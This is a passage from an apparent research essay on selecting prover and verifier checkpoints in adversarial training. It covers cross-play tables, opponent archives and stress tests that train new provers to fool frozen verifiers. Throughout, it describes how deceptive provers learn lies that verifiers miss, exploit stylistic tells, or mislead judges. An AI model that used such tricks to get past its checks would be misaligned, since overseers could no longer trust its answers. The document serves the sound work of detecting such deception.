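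With 20 provers, 20 verifiers and 500 questions, the provers write 10,000 answers and the verifiers give 200,000 verdicts. Debate takes more compute, because each critic also has to write a critique of every answer. Researchers who evolve game-playing programs have long faced this problem. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994) compares several schemes for pairing players in a single population of *n*. A generation takes (*n*²−*n*)/2 matches if everyone plays everyone, and *nk* if each player meets *k* opponents.

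Giving each prover five random verifiers would cut the table from 400 cells to 100, but a random sample estimates a prover's average score better than its worst-case score. If only two of the twenty verifiers can catch C's lies, a random five will miss both of them 55% of the time. It would be better to pick five verifiers whose verdicts often differ on a small trial set, and use the same five for every prover.

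### Lies that no saved verifier catches

Now suppose C's lies depend on a trick that all four verifiers miss, so each catches only 5% of the lies. C then scores 0.920 in every column and wins on the worst-case rule. An honest and capable prover would also score well with every verifier, so the developer would feel surer of C than the training log alone could justify. The table rules C out only if at least one saved verifier catches more than about 24% of its lies.

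Late provers are the most likely to escape detection this way. Each new verifier learns from earlier provers' answers, so many verifiers have had a chance to learn an early prover's tricks by the end of the run, but none has trained on the final prover's answers. The developer can reduce this advantage by training one more verifier on those answers after the run ends.

A late prover also has an advantage because it trained against the early verifiers and may still be able to satisfy them. The strict verifier from phase A could therefore be less strict with prover C than its phase A record suggests. Kenton and colleagues avoided most of these questions by matching only neighbouring checkpoints, but they were looking for cycles in training, not choosing a checkpoint to deploy.

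### Archives of past opponents

The practice of testing against old opponents comes from competitive co-evolution, in which two populations of programs, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other. A predator can get better at catching current prey while losing the ability to catch earlier prey. Rosin and Belew (1995), in *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution*, studied how to find opponents worth beating. They went on to propose a "hall of fame", an archive that keeps the best player of every generation as an opponent for new players. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, used a hall of fame, among other techniques, to evolve Go players without an existing Go program to measure them against.

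*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes local progress, against current opponents, from historical progress, against past ones, and global progress, against all possible ones. A training log shows at most local progress and a cross-play table adds historical progress, but a developer about to deploy a model cares about global progress. The researchers estimate global progress with opponents from independent runs. A developer could do the same by training a second prover-verifier pair from a different random seed and adding its verifiers to the table as columns. The provers under test were never trained on rewards from those verifiers, which may have learned to catch different tricks.

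The researchers compared four training methods, with ten runs of each, in which simulated predator robots chased prey robots. The robots improved in the long run under all four. Under three of the methods, including the hall of fame, they also went through periods of getting worse, though less often than they got better. They had no such periods under the fourth method, which trained each robot against ten opponents, then tested it against all eighty and kept a new version only if it did better against the whole group. Most of the opponents used to choose which robots to keep had played no part in the latest training, as with a held-out judge.

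Even this method produced a champion predator that caught most prey but spun on the spot when one particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. This weakness did not show in the predator's average score, and it would have shown in a worst-case score only if the test included that prey.

Unlike a robot predator, which is better if it catches more kinds of prey, a prover that satisfies more kinds of verifier may be either more honest or better at lying. Archives are therefore safer for training verifiers, as Kirchner and colleagues used them, than for training provers. A prover trained against every past verifier may learn lies that they all miss, and cross-play with those verifiers would then be of little use.

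### Testing a verifier with a new prover

If the developer plans to deploy the verifier, for instance to check answers from other models, the natural test is to freeze it and train a new prover to fool it. Anil and colleagues proposed this test in 2021. They argued that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of success because the prover may have a "tell", a superficial feature of its messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. A verifier can learn to be accurate against that prover by relying on the tell without checking anything, but it will then fail against a prover without the tell.

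Their paper describes two stress tests that freeze the verifier. The first continues to train the prover. The second starts from the message the prover would have sent and adjusts that message, rather than the prover's network, to make the verifier as likely as possible to accept it.

They ran both tests on their image task, where the prover points the verifier to a coloured plus sign, and on a simpler task. In the simpler task, the prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and always tries to get the verifier to answer 1. It can send any of 16 symbols, but not "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1. A careful verifier should therefore answer 1 only when it receives the symbol "1". For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer.

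| Task and test | Verifier trained with an adversarial prover | Verifier trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Bit, further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bit, direct adjustment of messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Image, further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Image, direct adjustment of messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

These figures seem to be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Anil and colleagues call them precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, but the captions also use the word "specificity". All the verifiers accepted every true claim, so if about half the claims are true, as in the training data, precision can't fall below 0.5, yet some of the figures are zero. If the figures are specificity, the cooperatively trained verifiers didn't catch any false claims.

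The near-perfect scores in the middle column partly reflect how the researchers chose which checkpoints to report. On the bit task, they kept training until the verifier passed the tests, so a score of 1.0 was the condition for stopping. On the image task, where the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training", they reported the checkpoint that did best against adjusted messages, and the best of four runs. This is an early case of choosing a checkpoint by stress test. The results show that some checkpoints were very hard to fool, but not that a typical one was. Confirming the selected checkpoint's score would require a new attack.

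Kirchner and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess whether a language model prover had written a solution in its helpful or its sneaky role, and repeated this for checkpoints 400 steps apart. By the end of the first round of training, the classifier could separate the two roles almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. Since helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, an early verifier could score well by recognising which role had written a solution.

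This matters for cross-play too. An early verifier may look strict in the table because it recognises the sneaky role's style. It might still accept a lie written in the helpful style, which the deployed prover would use.

Kirchner and colleagues then attacked their frozen verifiers with new provers that had only the sneaky role, so that sharing weights with the helpful role couldn't hold the attack back. The new provers used three different rewards:

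- the reward from the main training run;
- the verifier's score for wrong answers, with a fixed penalty for correct ones;
- the verifier's score alone, whether the answer was right or wrong.

The researchers counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed, rather than recording only whether it did. For rewards that depended on whether an answer was correct, an attack succeeded once 95% of the new prover's answers were wrong and the verifier rated them as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. Against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round.

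Counting steps is useful to a developer even when every checkpoint can eventually be fooled, because some will be much harder to fool than others. But the count applies only to the attacks tried, and Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete". In a separate run, they trained verifiers against provers whose only reward was the verifier's score. Those verifiers didn't always become harder to fool for provers trained on the other two rewards. Testing a verifier only against a new prover trained the same way as its earlier opponents may therefore make it look more robust than it is.

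Later work has made some of this testing easier. Kim and Lee restart the translator from the same base model in every round, as Kirchner and colleagues do with their prover. Each round is therefore also a fresh attack on the verifier the developer has just frozen, and the log already records how many steps the attack takes. But Kim and Lee show these curves for only two rounds, and each attack uses the same method as the last.

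Researchers have also studied provers that can send more than one message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalises the game of Anil and colleagues, and notes that Kirchner and colleagues trained on only the original version. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier and prover can exchange messages for up to twelve rounds. The researchers gave the prover, Sonnet 4.6, the right answers to science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and told it to defend wrong ones. They didn't tell the verifier, the smaller Haiku 4.5, about this instruction. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the researchers also told the prover to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

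Those rates of 6% and 9% are encouraging, but a prompted prover is a weak adversary. It gets no feedback on which lies worked, so it can't improve at them. A prover trained against the same verifier for thousands of steps would probably do better.

### Testing a prover with a new opponent

If the developer plans to deploy the prover, they instead freeze it and train a new verifier or critic on its answers.

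If a frozen prover's lies have a recognisable style, a new verifier that learns the style will catch them, because the prover can't change it. The developer should still train the verifier on answers from the role that will be deployed, because a verifier that has learned to spot the sneaky role may not detect the lies of the helpful one.

Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this. They froze a set of the proposer's solutions and trained a critic with access to the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying the solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly, which they think may be because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or its feedback was noisy. A developer who has labelled answers would therefore do better to train a new verifier on them than to train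 a critic to convince the judge.

Labels for wrong answers are easier to get than labels for deceptive ones, and some tasks have neither. Without labels, the developer can still reward a critic for getting answers rejected. But the critic may succeed by misleading the judge, as critics did at Google DeepMind.

One safeguard is to have the critic also attack answers that the developer knows to be good. If the critic gets 30% of a checkpoint's answers rejected, it is mostly just persuasive if it also gets 28% of the known good answers rejected, but has probably found real faults if it gets only 5% of them rejected. A person can also check whether the faults described in some of the successful critiques are real.

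The new opponent also has to know the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why long questioning may not make up for ignorance. In a formal interactive proof, if a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability at most *s*, it survives *T* rounds with probability at most

$$s^T$$

With *s* = 0.8, a false claim gets through twelve rounds no more than 7% of the time. But a language model near the limit of its knowledge may be unable to see the flaw in any round. If *s* is 0.99, a false claim could get through all twelve rounds up to 89% of the time. In the paper's experiments, the verifier separated good answers from bad ones well on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, the answers it accepted were hardly more accurate than the ones it rejected.

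### What a failed attack is worth

An attack that finds nothing makes hidden deception less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the attack is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a checkpoint has a deceptive habit that its judge misses, and that the new opponent would find such a habit 60% of the time. If the opponent finds nothing, the chance that the habit exists is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.4}{0.3\times0.4+0.7}\approx 0.15$$

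If another equally good, independent opponent also finds nothing, the chance drops to about 6%. But an opponent that uses the same method may well miss the habit for the same reason, so the chance stays close to 15%. Money for another attack is therefore better spent on trying a different reward or starting model than on a repeat.

The 60% in this example is the hardest number to get. A developer could estimate it by training a known deceptive habit into a copy of the checkpoint, then seeing whether the new opponent finds it. The estimate may be too high, because a habit that arose by itself during a long adversarial run could be better hidden than one the developer planted.

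Checkpoints can be compared fairly only if the attacks on them use the same starting model, number of steps and questions. Even then, training results vary with the random seed, so a checkpoint can rank first because the attack on it happened to be weak.

### A proposed order of tests

The sequence of tests below is a proposal for a developer with a fixed compute budget, and none of the experiments above tried the whole sequence. It runs the tests that need little compute on every checkpoint and those that need a lot on only a few. An attack that runs for 8,000 steps is as long as the longest rounds in the OpenAI experiment, so attacking twenty checkpoints would take about as much compute as twenty of those training rounds. Suppose instead that the developer wants to deploy a prover and has enough compute for eight attacks.

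1. Try the saved verifiers on a few hundred labelled answers from several checkpoints, and drop those that can't tell good answers from bad.
2. Build the cross-play table, with verifiers from an independent run if there are any. Keep the three provers with the best worst-case scores, taking them from different parts of the run because neighbouring checkpoints tend to share the same faults.
3. Train two new opponents against each of the three, from different random seeds, and test them on known good answers as well. Judge each prover by the more damaging of its two opponents. This takes six attacks.
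4. Use one of the remaining attacks on the winner, with a different method. Use the other on a copy of the winner with a planted habit, to find out how much a failed attack is worth.

A developer who plans to deploy the verifier can follow the same steps with the roles reversed. The developer first compares the saved verifiers by how many known lies they catch and how many honest answers they accept, then trains new provers against the best three.

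If the last attack exposes the winner, the developer should find out what the new opponent caught, and check whether the other checkpoints do the same thing, before turning to the runner-up. If they all do, choosing a different one won't help, and the developer will have to change the training. If there is only enough money for one attack, the best target is probably the winner of the cross-play table, since the table can't rule out lies that every saved verifier misses.
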